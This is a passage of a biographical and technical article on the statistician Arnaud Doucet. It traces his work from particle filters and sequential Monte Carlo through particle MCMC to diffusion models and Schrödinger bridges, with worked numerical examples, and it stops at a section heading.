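# Arnaud Doucet: His Career and Work, from Particle Filters to Diffusion Models

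## Training in France and the first work on particle filters, 1997 to 2005

Arnaud Doucet, born in 1970, is a French-trained statistician who became known for his work on Monte Carlo methods, which use random samples to approximate a probability distribution or an average over it. According to his home page, he is now a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, where he leads a team working on generative AI, and a visiting professor at Oxford, where he held a chair until 2024. His early reputation came from his work on particle filters, algorithms that track a changing quantity that can't be observed directly.

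### Doctorate and first posts

Doucet received his doctorate from the University of Paris XI, in Orsay, in 1997. His thesis, *Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian estimation of hidden Markovian models*, dealt with radiation signals from nuclear measurement. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved quantity changes at random while an instrument records noisy measurements of it, and the task is to estimate the quantity from those measurements. One part of the thesis covered online methods, which update the estimate as each measurement arrives, and presented existing Monte Carlo algorithms together with his own extensions. The remaining chapters covered offline methods, which use a complete record, with applications such as estimating the varying rate of a random stream of counts.

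Patrick Duvaut supervised Doucet's doctoral thesis. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Patrick Duvaut* entry lists one other doctoral student, Christophe Andrieu, who finished at Orsay in 1998 and became one of Doucet's most frequent co-authors. In 1995, the French journal *Traitement du Signal* rejected Doucet's first journal paper, on filtering radiation signals. He still includes the paper on his publication list at the University of Oxford, with a note that he nearly gave up academia over the rejection.

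After his doctorate, Doucet worked for three years as a Research Associate in the Signal Processing Group of the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering, then left for a Senior Lectureship at the University of Melbourne. The department's *Fast Breaking Paper*, a notice from about 2002, reports the Cambridge post, but the CV in the Institute of Statistical Mathematics' *Announcement of the Awardee of the Fifth Akaike Memorial Lecture Award* (2024) lists nothing between the doctorate and a post in Melbourne in 2001. His publications fit the notice's account, since he wrote a Cambridge technical report in 1998 and still listed a Cambridge address in the summer of 2000. He returned to Cambridge as a University Lecturer in September 2002 and stayed until 2005.

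The research post also explains how Doucet could have supervised two Cambridge PhD students when he was not yet a lecturer. In *Oxford University Research group*, he lists Nando de Freitas, who finished in 1999, and Jaco Vermaak, who finished in 2000. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Arnaud Doucet* entry also names him as adviser to both, though it dates de Freitas's degree to 2000. Doucet's list probably includes students he supervised jointly or informally, since for the later Cambridge years it names Adam Johansen and Nikolas Kantas, whom the records of the University of Cambridge's signal-processing group assign to Bill Fitzgerald and Sumeetpal Singh.

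### Posterior distributions and Markov chain Monte Carlo

Nearly all of this work is Bayesian. A statistician starts with a prior distribution p(x) for an unknown x and a model p(y | x) of how the data y arise from it. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior distribution, the probabilities assigned to x once the data have been taken into account:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y).

The denominator p(y) is the likelihood of the data under the whole model. It is an integral over every possible x, and nobody can compute it exactly except in a few special cases.

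Given N independent draws from the posterior, the average of any function over the draws estimates its posterior mean. The variance of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and Doucet (2015), in his lectures *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for Bayesian Computation*, stresses that this rate does not depend on the dimension of x. However, exact draws are rarely available.

Importance sampling avoids this problem by drawing from a convenient distribution q(x), called the proposal. Each draw receives an importance weight, p(y | x) p(x) / q(x), which corrects for the difference between the proposal and the posterior. The weights are divided by their sum, so p(y) need not be known, and weighted averages of the draws then estimate posterior means.

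Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk instead, built so that in the long run it visits values in proportion to their posterior probability. In the Metropolis-Hastings version, a chain standing at x draws a candidate x′ from a proposal q(x′ | x) and moves there with probability

α = min{1, [p(x′ | y) q(x | x′)] / [p(x | y) q(x′ | x)]}.

Otherwise it stays at x and counts it again. p(y) cancels again. Suppose an instrument reads 1.2 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the prior is flat and the proposal is symmetric. The density of that reading is 0.194 if the true value is 0 and 0.391 if it is 1. The chain therefore always accepts a move from 0 to 1 but accepts the return move only about half the time. As a result, it visits the neighbourhood of 1 about twice as often as that of 0.

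MCMC works well for a fixed data set but poorly for tracking, because every new reading changes the posterior and the sampler has to start again on a longer record.

### The particle filter, step by step

Tracking problems usually take the form of a state-space model, in which a hidden state changes over time and is observed only through noisy measurements. The density p(xₖ | xₖ₋₁) describes how the state changes, and p(yₖ | xₖ) describes how the measurement depends on the state. If both relationships are linear with Gaussian noise, the Kalman filter gives the exact posterior distribution of the state at each step. For other models, engineers long relied on the extended Kalman filter, which uses a linear approximation of the model and approximates the posterior with a single Gaussian.

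Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993), in *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*, represented the posterior by a cloud of random samples instead. Their "bootstrap filter" repeats three operations:

- Propagate: move each particle by drawing from p(xₖ | xₖ₋₁), with fresh random noise for each.
- Weight: give each particle a weight proportional to p(yₖ | xₖ), the density of the new observation if that particle were the true state.
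- Resample: draw N particles from the weighted set, with replacement, and reset all weights to 1/N.

Suppose four equally weighted particles have just moved to −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the reading is the same 1.2, with noise of standard deviation 1.

| Particle | Density of the reading | Weight | Expected copies after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.035 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.194 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
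| 1 | 0.391 | 0.43 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.32 | 1.27 |

Weighting the particles by the reading moves their mean from 0.5 to about 1.03. The usual measure of how evenly the weights are spread is the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 3, so the four weighted particles are roughly equivalent to three equally weighted ones. Resampling will probably duplicate the particle at 1 and has an 85% chance of dropping the one at −1. Any duplicates separate at the next propagation because each receives its own noise.

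The average of the four densities in the table, about 0.228, estimates how probable the reading was given everything observed before it. Multiplying such averages over all time steps gives an estimate of the likelihood of the entire record. This estimate takes almost no extra computation, and it later became central to particle MCMC.

Gordon and colleagues first tested their bootstrap filter on a strongly nonlinear one-dimensional series. The true state fell inside the extended Kalman filter's 95% region only about 30% of the time, while the bootstrap filter's estimate, with 500 particles, usually stayed very close to the true state. In a harder test, a fixed observer tracked a moving target from its bearing alone. The extended Kalman filter soon lost the target, but the bootstrap filter kept tracking it with 4,000 particles and some special measures. Gordon and colleagues conceded that they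 had applied the extended Kalman filter naively and that a change of coordinates might have helped it.

Doucet did not invent the particle filter. In *An overview of existing methods and recent advances in sequential Monte Carlo*, Cappé, Godsill and Moulines write that the 1993 paper is commonly regarded as introducing the first modern method of its kind. Genshiro Kitagawa and Pierre Del Moral were working on closely related filters in the same decade. Control engineers had tried sequential importance sampling around 1970, but their computers were too slow for it to be of much use.

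### The 2000 paper with Godsill and Andrieu

What the field lacked in the late 1990s was a common account. Researchers in tracking, statistics, econometrics and control had produced similar algorithms separately and under different names. Doucet, Godsill and Andrieu (2000), in *On sequential Monte Carlo sampling methods for Bayesian filtering*, put them in a single framework, now usually called sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), in which the propagation step may draw from any proposal π(xₖ | xₖ₋₁, yₖ). The weight then follows a single rule:

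wₖ ∝ wₖ₋₁ × p(yₖ | xₖ) p(xₖ | xₖ₋₁) / π(xₖ | xₖ₋₁, yₖ).

If π is the state's transition density, two terms cancel and the weights reduce to those of the bootstrap filter. This choice is easy, but the particles move before the filter uses the new reading. If the instrument in the example had read 6 instead of 1.2, the particle at 2 would have received 99% of the weight and the effective sample size would have dropped to about 1.

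The best proposal is p(xₖ | xₖ₋₁, yₖ), which takes the reading into account and, given a particle's previous position, adds no variance to its weight. Suppose the state takes a random step of variance 1 and the instrument adds noise of variance 1. If a particle is at −1 and the reading is 1.2, its next position is drawn from a distribution centred on 0.1, halfway between the two. This proposal was known in the 1970s, but it is seldom usable directly because most models offer no way to draw from it or to compute the corresponding weight. The new suggestion was to approximate it with a Gaussian fitted separately to each particle, either by linearising the observation equation, as the extended Kalman filter does, or by expanding the logarithm of the ideal proposal around its peak. Because the weights correct for the approximation, the particle filter, unlike the extended Kalman filter, still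 converges to the right answer as the number of particles grows.

They also replaced resampling at every step with a rule: resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, N/3 in their experiments. The worked example, with an effective size of 3 out of 4, would not trigger it. On the one-dimensional series that Gordon and colleagues had used, 100 simulated records of 500 steps each gave these results:

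| Particles | Error, bootstrap filter | Error, transition proposal | Error, linearised proposal | Steps resampled, transition | Steps resampled, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.67 | 6.01 | 5.54 | 22.4% | 8.9% |
| 500 | 5.27 | 5.59 | 5.23 | 17.7% | 6.5% |
| 5,000 | 5.04 | 5.07 | 5.01 | 12.3% | 5.3% |

The filter is only slightly more accurate than the bootstrap filter overall, and at 250 particles the bootstrap filter had the lower error, 5.32 against 5.46. The clear benefit is that the filter resamples less than half as often as it does with the transition proposal. The one-dimensional state and precise observations favoured the linearised proposal, so the experiment is weak evidence for such proposals in general.

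The paper's other main tool, Rao-Blackwellisation, means computing exactly whatever one can and sampling only the rest. For example, a target might switch at random between a few modes of flight and move linearly with Gaussian noise within each mode. Given the sequence of modes, a Kalman filter yields the exact distribution of position and speed. Each particle therefore needs only a sampled sequence of modes and the mean and covariance from its own Kalman filter. The weights vary less than if the particles also sampled position and speed. This tool also had a precedent, a 1977 Japanese algorithm for switching systems, which Doucet and colleagues identified as a special case. With de Freitas, Kevin Murphy and Stuart Russell, Doucet brought the idea to artificial intelligence in *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, where a graph of dependencies between variables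 shows which of them a program can handle exactly.

By 2002 a citation index had listed the 2000 paper as a "fast breaking paper", a label for recent work whose citations were rising unusually fast.

### Weight degeneracy and high dimensions

Without resampling, a particle filter built this way must eventually fail. Doucet and colleagues extended an earlier theorem to show that the variance of the weights can only grow over time, and in practice one particle holds nearly all the weight after a few steps. If one particle's path passes 0.2 from every reading and another's passes 0.8 away, a single reading favours the closer path by a factor of 0.391/0.290, or 1.35, and twenty readings favour it by a factor of about 400.

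Resampling stops the build-up, but the particles are no longer independent, which complicates the convergence theory, and duplicates reduce their variety. The surviving particles share only a handful of ancestors far enough back in time, so the filter can approximate the present well and the distant past poorly. The 2000 paper partly addressed this with a backward pass that uses later data to reweight the particles stored at each earlier time, though the computation required grows with the square of the number of particles. *Maximum a posteriori sequence estimation using Monte Carlo particle filters* (Godsill, Doucet and West, 2001) addressed the related problem of finding the single most probable path through the stored particles.

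High dimension is a worse problem, because the same multiplication happens within a single time step. If the state has 20 coordinates and the instrument reads each of them once, a particle 0.2 away in every coordinate outweighs one 0.8 away by the same factor of 400, and resampling comes too late to help. Gordon and colleagues already expected the number of particles needed to rise rapidly with dimension, but thought independent components would be harmless. That is true only if each component has its own filter. If each particle has one weight for the whole state, the factors multiply even when the components are independent.

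Most remedies of the period keep particles distinct or move them to more probable states. Gordon and colleagues "roughened" their particles with a little noise and rejected those that the next reading would make very unlikely. When the target passed close to the observer, they rejected about 100,000 candidates in a single step to keep 4,000. Others followed each resampling with an MCMC move, which separates duplicates without changing the distribution they represent. Better proposals also help, as does Rao-Blackwellisation, which reduces the number of dimensions to sample. None of these methods removes the underlying difficulty. In the 1990s, geophysicists, who work with very high-dimensional states, used the ensemble Kalman filter instead. It shifts particles towards the data by a linear correction rather than weighting them, and Künsch (2013) describes it as more stable in high dimensions.

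Particle filters also have difficulty estimating fixed parameters, such as an unknown noise variance. These parameters do not change over time, so propagation never creates new values, and each resampling step can only remove some. Doucet, Godsill and Andrieu described this as an unresolved weakness of their methods and suggested that combining them with MCMC might fix it.

### The 2001 book and the return to Cambridge

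In June 2001, while Doucet was in Melbourne's electrical engineering department, Springer published *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in Practice*, which he edited with de Freitas and Gordon. Gordon was the first author of the bootstrap filter paper, and Adrian Smith, his co-author on it, wrote the foreword. The 26 chapters cover convergence theory, ways to improve the basic filter, and applications from robots finding their position in a building to fault detection in marine diesel engines. Doucet co-wrote two of them, the introduction with his fellow editors and a chapter with Andrieu and Elena Punskaya that applies particle filters to digital communications. Most of the methods in the book are the work of its other contributors, but the editors selected the material and gave people who had been publishing in separate literatures a shared starting point.

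Much of his other work up to 2005 was also with people from his first Cambridge period. He and Andrieu published a paper on particle filters for partly Gaussian models in 2002, and he, Vermaak, Andrieu and Godsill applied particle methods to cleaning up noisy speech. He and Dan Crisan wrote a survey of convergence results "for practitioners". In 2003 he, Andrieu, de Freitas and Michael Jordan published an introduction to MCMC for researchers in machine learning, a field he later joined. He also kept working on the problem of fixed parameters. He and V. B. Tadić published a method for it in 2003, but on his publication list he now advises visitors to read a later paper in *Biometrika* instead.

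## Vancouver, Tokyo and Oxford: new sampling methods, 2005 to 2018

In 2005 Doucet moved from Cambridge to the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, where he was an associate professor until 2011. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Arnaud Doucet* profile, he held a Canada Research Chair in Stochastic Computation there. He supervised students in statistics and computer science. In 2009 he was also a full-time project professor in Tokyo at the Institute of Statistical Mathematics, which he has often visited since. He became Professor of Statistics at Oxford in 2011 and was a fellow of Hertford College.

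His best-known work from these years applies particle methods to problems other than tracking. One is estimating fixed parameters, which he and his co-authors had left unsolved in 2000.

### SMC samplers

A particle filter works through a sequence of posterior distributions because new data keep arriving. Many statistical problems have only one posterior, for one complete data set. SMC samplers create an artificial sequence that starts from a distribution that is easy to sample and ends at the target. Del Moral and Doucet (2002) introduced the method in a Cambridge technical report, *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*, and Del Moral, Doucet and Jasra (2006) published the journal version under the same title. Doucet lists Ajay Jasra as a former Cambridge postdoc in his group.

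A common choice of sequence is tempering, which brings in the data gradually:

πₙ(x) ∝ p(x) p(y | x)^φₙ, with φₙ rising from 0 to 1.

When φ is 0 the distribution is the prior, which is usually easy to sample, and when φ is 1 it is the posterior. For each increase in φ, the sampler does the following:

- Reweight: multiply each particle's weight by p(y | x) raised to the power φₙ − φₙ₋₁.
- Resample: draw a new set of particles if the effective sample size is too low.
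- Move: apply an MCMC step that leaves πₙ unchanged to each particle.

In the earlier four-particle example, a reading of 6 put nearly all the weight on the particle at 2. Raising the likelihood to the power 0.1 gives that particle only 46% of the weight, and the effective sample size is still about 3. The MCMC moves can then carry the particles towards the reading before φ rises again. In the lecture slides *SMC samplers*, Chopin describes how to automate the process by choosing each increase in φ so that the effective sample size falls to half the number of particles, and by setting the size of the MCMC steps from the spread of the particles.

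The moves need not be MCMC steps. After an arbitrary move from x to x′, drawn from a density Kₙ(x′ | x), the distribution of the new positions is an integral that nobody can usually compute, so the ordinary importance weight is unavailable. The solution is to add an artificial backward density Lₙ₋₁(x | x′) and to weight the pair of positions instead:

wₙ ∝ wₙ₋₁ × πₙ(x′) Lₙ₋₁(x | x′) / [πₙ₋₁(x) Kₙ(x′ | x)].

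L is a probability density in x, so integrating over x leaves the correct target for x′. A poor choice of L only makes the weights more variable. If K is an MCMC step and L is its time reversal, the formula reduces to the tempering weight above. Radford Neal's annealed importance sampling and an earlier method by Chopin, which adds data in batches, are also special cases.

Multiplying the average weight factors from each stage gives an estimate of p(y), which statisticians use to compare models and which ordinary MCMC does not directly provide. The drawback is that every particle needs its own MCMC moves at every stage. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Bayesian Computation*, Del Moral, Doucet and Jasra (2007) observed that SMC also suited problems where MCMC was the standard choice, but that few people yet used it for them.

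### Particle MCMC

Particle MCMC estimates hidden states and fixed parameters together. For a state-space model with parameters θ, such as noise variances, and observations y, standard MCMC alternates between updating θ and updating the hidden path. It can usually change only a short stretch of the path at a time, and it moves slowly when neighbouring states depend strongly on each other. Running Metropolis-Hastings on θ alone would avoid this, but computing the acceptance probability would require the likelihood p(y | θ), an integral over every possible path.

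A particle filter estimates that likelihood as a by-product. Andrieu, Doucet and Holenstein (2010), in *Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo methods*, used the estimate in place of the true value. Roman Holenstein took his doctorate at UBC and is on Doucet's list of students. The algorithm, called particle marginal Metropolis-Hastings, starts with a parameter value θ and its likelihood estimate p̂(y | θ), then repeats three steps:

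1. Propose a new value θ′ from q(θ′ | θ).
2. Run a complete particle filter with the parameters set to θ′. Record its likelihood estimate p̂(y | θ′), and draw one of its final paths in proportion to the weights.
3. Accept θ′ and the new path with probability

α = min{1, [p̂(y | θ′) p(θ′) q(θ | θ′)] / [p̂(y | θ) p(θ) q(θ′ | θ)]}.

After a rejection, the chain keeps θ, its path and its old likelihood estimate.

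With a flat prior and a symmetric proposal, only the two estimates remain in the ratio. Suppose the current estimate is 0.228, as in the earlier four-particle example, and the filter returns 0.171 for the proposed value. The acceptance probability is 0.171/0.228, or 0.75. The program draws a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the proposed value if the number is below 0.75. Otherwise it reuses the 0.228 for the next proposal.

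One might expect the noise in the estimates to distort the answer. It does not, because the estimate is unbiased: averaged over all possible runs of the filter, it equals the true likelihood. This holds for any number of particles, provided that resampling gives each particle, on average, copies in proportion to its weight. Let u stand for all the random numbers in one run and m(u) for their density, and consider the joint distribution

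π̃(θ, u) ∝ p(θ) p̂(y | θ, u) m(u).

Integrating over u turns p̂ into p(y | θ) and leaves p(θ) p(y | θ), which is proportional to the exact posterior. The algorithm is an ordinary Metropolis-Hastings chain on the pair (θ, u). It proposes θ′ from q and u′ from m, and the m terms cancel in the acceptance ratio. The distribution of θ therefore converges to the exact posterior even if the filter uses few particles, and the number of particles affects only how fast it converges.

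A small example shows why the chain must keep its old estimate. Suppose θ can only be A or B, which are equally probable beforehand and have the same true likelihood, 0.2. The filter always returns 0.2 for A, but for B it returns 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability. If the chain always proposes the other value, it leaves B sooner after a low estimate and stays longer after a high one. These effects balance, so the chain spends half its time at each value, as it should. If it instead re-estimated the current value's likelihood at every step, it would spend about 53% of its time at A.

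Mark Beaumont had already used likelihood estimates in this way in genetics in 2003, and Andrieu and Gareth Roberts had developed the theory of what they called the "pseudo-marginal" method. In economics, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez had independently proposed a simple version of the same algorithm, using a particle filter, but only as an approximation. Andrieu and colleagues proved that the algorithm is exact and that it correctly samples both the parameters and the hidden path.

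The same argument led to a second algorithm, particle Gibbs. It draws θ given the current path, runs a particle filter that keeps this path through every resampling step, and then draws a new path from the filter's output. If the filter could drop the old path, the algorithm would no longer target the exact posterior.

### A test on a difficult series

Andrieu and colleagues tested both algorithms on the nonlinear series that Gordon and colleagues used in 1993. Each observation depends on the square of the hidden state, so the sign of the state is uncertain and the posterior has several peaks. They simulated 500 observations and estimated two noise levels with 5,000 particles and 50,000 iterations. For comparison, they ran a standard sampler that updates one state at a time, with about the same amount of computation.

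On most runs, the standard sampler became trapped around one peak and overestimated the noise in the state. The particle samplers started from the same values and never became trapped there. The standard sampler also appeared to mix well, so a user might not have noticed the problem.

The test fixed the model's other constants at their true values, which Michael Johannes, Nick Polson and Seung Yae criticised in the published discussion. Doucet and his co-authors replied by estimating five parameters from an easier series of 100 observations. Particle Gibbs needed only 150 particles and seven minutes, and repeated runs agreed closely. With vague priors, however, chains with poor starting values sometimes got stuck for a while.

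A second application fitted a model of changing volatility to about 1,000 standardised returns of the Standard & Poor's 500 share index. A computer can simulate the model's next state, but no formula gives that state's probability density. This rules out many standard samplers, but particle MCMC works as long as the program can simulate the state and compute the density of each observation.

### Cost, sticking chains and two remedies

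The Royal Statistical Society discussed the paper at a meeting in October 2009, and many of the comments were about how much computation its method required. Simon Godsill, Doucet's co-author on the 2000 paper, praised it but noted that every iteration needs a full run of the particle filter. Thomas Flury and Neil Shephard, who had already used the method in econometrics, were tempted to call it "computationally brutal". The 500-observation test required 125 billion particle moves.

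Other discussants reported running times. Pierre Jacob and three colleagues needed more than a day for a series of 945 observations, while a fast approximate method took one second and was very accurate. They conceded that their program might be inefficient. Andrew Golightly and Darren Wilkinson found that particle MCMC with 1,000 particles explored the posterior about as well as a sampler they had designed for this kind of model. Particle MCMC took about 40 times as much computing time but was much easier to program.

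Noisy estimates also make the chain stick. If one run of the filter overestimates the likelihood tenfold, an equally good proposal with an accurate estimate has only a one in ten chance of acceptance, and the chain may stay where it is for many iterations. Longer records make this worse. With 500 particles, Miguel Belmonte and Omiros Papaspiliopoulos saw the acceptance rate fall from 0.606 for 100 observations to 0.003 for 10,000. Particle Gibbs did not slow down in the same test, a result so good that it puzzled the paper's authors.

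More particles reduce the noise but make each iteration slower. In their 2010 reply, Andrieu and colleagues wrote that a generally valid rule for the best number was beyond their current understanding. Doucet, Pitt and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient implementation of Markov chain Monte Carlo when using an unbiased likelihood estimator*, which appeared in its final form in 2015, offered one. It concerns the standard deviation of the logarithm of the likelihood estimate, which a user can measure by running the filter several times at one plausible parameter value:

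| If a chain using the exact likelihood would be | Aim for a standard deviation of about |
|---|---|
| Efficient | 1.0 |
| Inefficient | 1.7 |
| Of unknown efficiency, the usual case | 1.2 |

An inefficient chain tolerates more noise because it is already slow. The variance of the log estimate is roughly proportional to 1/N, so if 200 particles give a standard deviation of 2.4, reducing it to 1.2 takes about 800. With Gaussian noise, the chain accepts about 40% of proposals that are exactly as good as its current value when the standard deviation is 1.2, and about 3% when it is 3.

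The rule assumes that the noise is Gaussian and has the same distribution at every parameter value. Doucet and his co-authors acknowledged that the second assumption does not hold in practice, but expected it to be a reasonable approximation when the noise varies little across the probable parameter values. They also minimised an upper bound on the computing time, because they could not minimise the time itself in general.

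The rule does not stop costs from rising with the length of the record. To hold the noise steady, N must grow in proportion to T, and each run of the filter takes N × T particle moves, so the cost of an iteration grows as T². Deligiannidis, Doucet and Pitt (2015), in *The Correlated Pseudo-Marginal Method*, reduced this growth by making the errors in the two estimates similar. If both are 30% too high, their ratio is still right. The method stores the random numbers u behind the current estimate and changes them only slightly for the next one:

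u′ = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) ε,

where ε is a fresh set of standard normal numbers and ρ is close to 1. Setting ρ to 0 gives back the original method.

During resampling, a tiny change in u can make the filter copy a quite different particle. The correlated method therefore first sorts the particles along a Hilbert curve, a path through space that keeps most neighbouring points close together, so that a small change in u tends to select a nearby particle.

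For models whose hidden variables are independent of each other, the theory suggests that N only needs to grow about as fast as √T, which reduces the computation per iteration to roughly T^1.5. For state-space models, the evidence comes from experiments. Across both kinds of model, Deligiannidis and colleagues found the correlated version 20 to 50 times more efficient with a few hundred observations and more than 100 times more efficient with a few thousand.

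Anthony Lee, who had a master's degree from UBC and is also on Doucet's list, had proposed a simpler correlated scheme with Chris Holmes in the 2009 discussion. They tested it on a model with a known likelihood, so they could compare each decision to accept or reject with that of an exact chain. In 50,000 steps, the ordinary particle sampler's decision differed from the exact chain's 13,065 times, and theirs differed 2,333 times. Their sorting method did not extend easily to states with more than one dimension.

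The early part of any MCMC chain depends on where it started, and running many short chains in parallel does not remove the resulting bias. In *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo for intractable target distributions* (2018), Middleton, Deligiannidis and colleagues, including Doucet, used pairs of chains constructed to meet after a finite time. The differences between the chains before they meet provide a correction that cancels the bias on average.

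### The bouncy particle sampler

Bouchard-Côté, Vollmer and Doucet (2015), in *The Bouncy Particle Sampler*, developed an MCMC method without rejections. Its "particle" is a single moving point, unlike the weighted samples of a particle filter. It travels in a straight line at constant velocity v until it bounces, which happens at random times. The bounce rate depends on U(x), minus the logarithm of the target density, which rises as the point enters less probable regions. The rate equals the slope of U in the direction of travel, or zero if U is falling. At a bounce, v reflects off the surface of constant density, as a ball does off a wall. For a standard normal target in one dimension, a point that leaves 0 at speed 1 has a bounce rate equal to its distance from 0. It reaches 2 before turning back with probability e⁻², or about 14%. The sampler also redraws the velocity from time to time,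 since otherwise the point could miss parts of the space. Averages along the whole path estimate posterior means. The original scheme came from physics, and *Bouncy Hybrid Sampler as a Unifying Device* (2018) credits it to Peters and de With in 2012. Bouchard-Côté and colleagues reformulated it using Poisson processes, which model events at random times. This made exact simulation possible for many more models, and in their experiments the sampler compared well with leading methods, including on high-dimensional models and large data sets.

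### The Oxford group and honours

Around 2013 or 2014, Doucet and George Deligiannidis started a joint research group, D², at Oxford. It worked mainly on computational statistics at first and later on machine learning as well. Doucet now writes that the group will close once its last doctoral student graduates.

Doucet lists 20 people with Oxford doctorates, without separating his own students from those he shared with others. Fourteen now work in industry, including Andrew Campbell, James Thornton and Emilien Dupont at Google DeepMind, Joe Benton and Bobby He at Anthropic, and Fabian Falck at Microsoft AI. The other six are in academic research, including Chris Maddison at the University of Toronto and Jeremy Heng at ESSEC Business School in Singapore. Nine of the ten postdocs he lists from the Oxford years hold academic posts, including Pierre Jacob at ESSEC and Sebastian Vollmer, co-author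 of the bouncy particle sampler paper, at Kaiserslautern. The tenth, Valentin De Bortoli, is at Google DeepMind.

Several people from the Vancouver years also became prominent. Lee is a professor at Bristol, former postdoc François Caron is a professor at Oxford, and Matt Hoffman is a senior staff research scientist at DeepMind.

Doucet gave a Medallion Lecture of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics in 2016 and became a fellow of the institute in 2017. In 2020 the Royal Statistical Society awarded him the Guy Medal in Silver. The citation, in *Announcing our honours recipients for 2020* (2020), credits the papers on SMC samplers and particle MCMC and his work on the bouncy particle sampler with each establishing a new sub-area of computational statistics.

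## From Oxford to Google DeepMind: diffusion models and Schrödinger bridges, 2019 to 2025

Doucet joined DeepMind while he still held his Oxford chair, but accounts differ on the date. According to the CV from the Institute of Statistical Mathematics, he became a Senior Staff Research Scientist there in 2019 and went full-time in April 2023. The biography for his 2024 talk *From Diffusion Models to Schrödinger Bridges*, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, dates the post from 2023. On his Oxford page, Doucet writes that he held both posts until 2024 and is now full-time at DeepMind. These accounts are mostly consistent if he worked part-time at DeepMind from 2019, went full-time in 2023 and gave up the chair a year later. *Score-Based Diffusion meets Annealed Importance Sampling* (2022), by Doucet, Grathwohl and colleagues, lists DeepMind as the affiliation of every author, which supports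 a start before 2023.

In these years his research turned to generative models, which produce new data resembling a given collection, such as a set of photographs. His closest collaborator was Valentin De Bortoli, his former Oxford postdoc, who is first or joint first author of the main papers on Schrödinger bridges and speculative sampling described below. Doucet is the last author of these papers.

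### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns data into noise. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015, and groups led by Jonathan Ho and Yang Song developed it in 2020 and 2021. In a common version, which Heng, De Bortoli and Doucet (2023) describe in *Diffusion Schrödinger Bridges for Bayesian Computation*, each data point X₀ shrinks towards zero while random noise accumulates. After time t it has become

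Xₜ = e^(−t/2) X₀ + √(1 − e^(−t)) ε,

where ε is a standard normal random number. For large t almost nothing of X₀ remains, so the result is close to pure Gaussian noise whatever the data were.

Running the process backwards requires the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, ∇ log pₜ(x). It points towards more probable values. The reverse process Y starts from noise and follows

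dY = [½Y + ∇ log pₜ(Y)] dt + dW,

where t now runs down from T to 0 and dW is fresh noise.

The score depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so nobody can compute it directly. If the original value x₀ were known, the score would be (e^(−t/2) x₀ − x) / (1 − e^(−t)). In training, a program adds noise to known data and adjusts a neural network to predict this quantity from x and t alone, minimizing the squared error. The best prediction is the average of this quantity over all the original values that could have led to x, which equals the score.

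Suppose the data are −1 and 1, equally often, and the forward process has shrunk them to 0.8 of their size and added noise of standard deviation 0.6. A noisy value of 0.5 came from 1 about 90% of the time and from −1 about 10% of the time. The formula gives 0.83 for 1 and −3.61 for −1, so the average weighted by these probabilities is about 0.4. Because this is positive, the reverse process tends to move the value up towards 1.

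To generate a new sample, the program draws Gaussian noise and follows the reverse equation in small steps, often hundreds of them, calling the network at each one. The noising also has to run long enough for the reverse process to start from pure noise. At T = 1 a data point still keeps 61% of its original size, which is too much. At T = 10 it keeps only 0.7%, but the longer run needs more steps.

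*Riemannian Score-Based Generative Modelling* (De Bortoli, Mathieu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to data on curved surfaces. Ordinary Gaussian noise would push a point on the Earth's surface off it, so the noising and its reversal have to follow the surface. The paper won a NeurIPS Outstanding Paper Award, which, according to the University of Oxford, went to only 13 of more than 8,000 submissions. Doucet said at the time that the group was working on applications from protein modelling to robotics.

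### The Schrödinger bridge

A Schrödinger bridge offers a way to avoid the long noising run. It is the random process closest to a given reference process among those that start and end at two prescribed distributions. The problem goes back to a 1932 paper by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P | Q), the average of log(P/Q) over paths drawn from P, which is zero only when P and Q are the same. The bridge is

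P* = arg min { KL(P | Q) : P₀ = π₀, P_T = π₁ }.

For a generative model, Q is the noising process, π₀ the data distribution and π₁ Gaussian noise. The definition fixes the end distribution, so T can be short.

Both distributions can also be data, such as photographs of cats and of wild animals. If Q is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, the bridge tends to pair each starting point with a nearby end point, while keeping some randomness in the pairing. This is a form of optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving points as little as possible overall. It suits image translation, where the output should resemble the input but there are no matched pairs to learn from.

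The standard way to compute a bridge is iterative proportional fitting, which corrects the two end distributions in turn. Suppose a process has two states, A and B. Under the reference it starts in either with probability 0.5 and ends where it started with probability 0.8. The bridge must keep the equal start but end in A with probability 0.7. With starting states as rows and end states as columns, the reference is the table [[0.4, 0.1], [0.1, 0.4]]. Each round scales the columns to sum to 0.7 and 0.3, then scales the rows to sum to 0.5 each, which disturbs the columns again, but by less:

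| Stage | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B | Total ending in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| Round 1 | 0.452 | 0.048 | 0.184 | 0.316 | 0.636 |
| Round 2 | 0.463 | 0.037 | 0.219 | 0.281 | 0.682 |
| Round 3 | 0.466 | 0.034 | 0.230 | 0.270 | 0.695 |
| Limit | 0.467 | 0.033 | 0.233 | 0.267 | 0.700 |

Each round removes about 70% of the remaining gap. The limit has a divergence of 0.125 from the reference. Choosing the start and end independently would also give the right totals, but with a divergence of 0.305.

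Scaling a column leaves the proportions within it unchanged, so 80% of the paths that end in A still started in A. The column step is therefore the same as drawing the end state from its new distribution and running the reference process backwards. The row step runs the resulting process forwards from the correct starting distribution. Diffusion models can already learn such reversals for images, where the table would be too large for any program to store.

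### Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge and its costs

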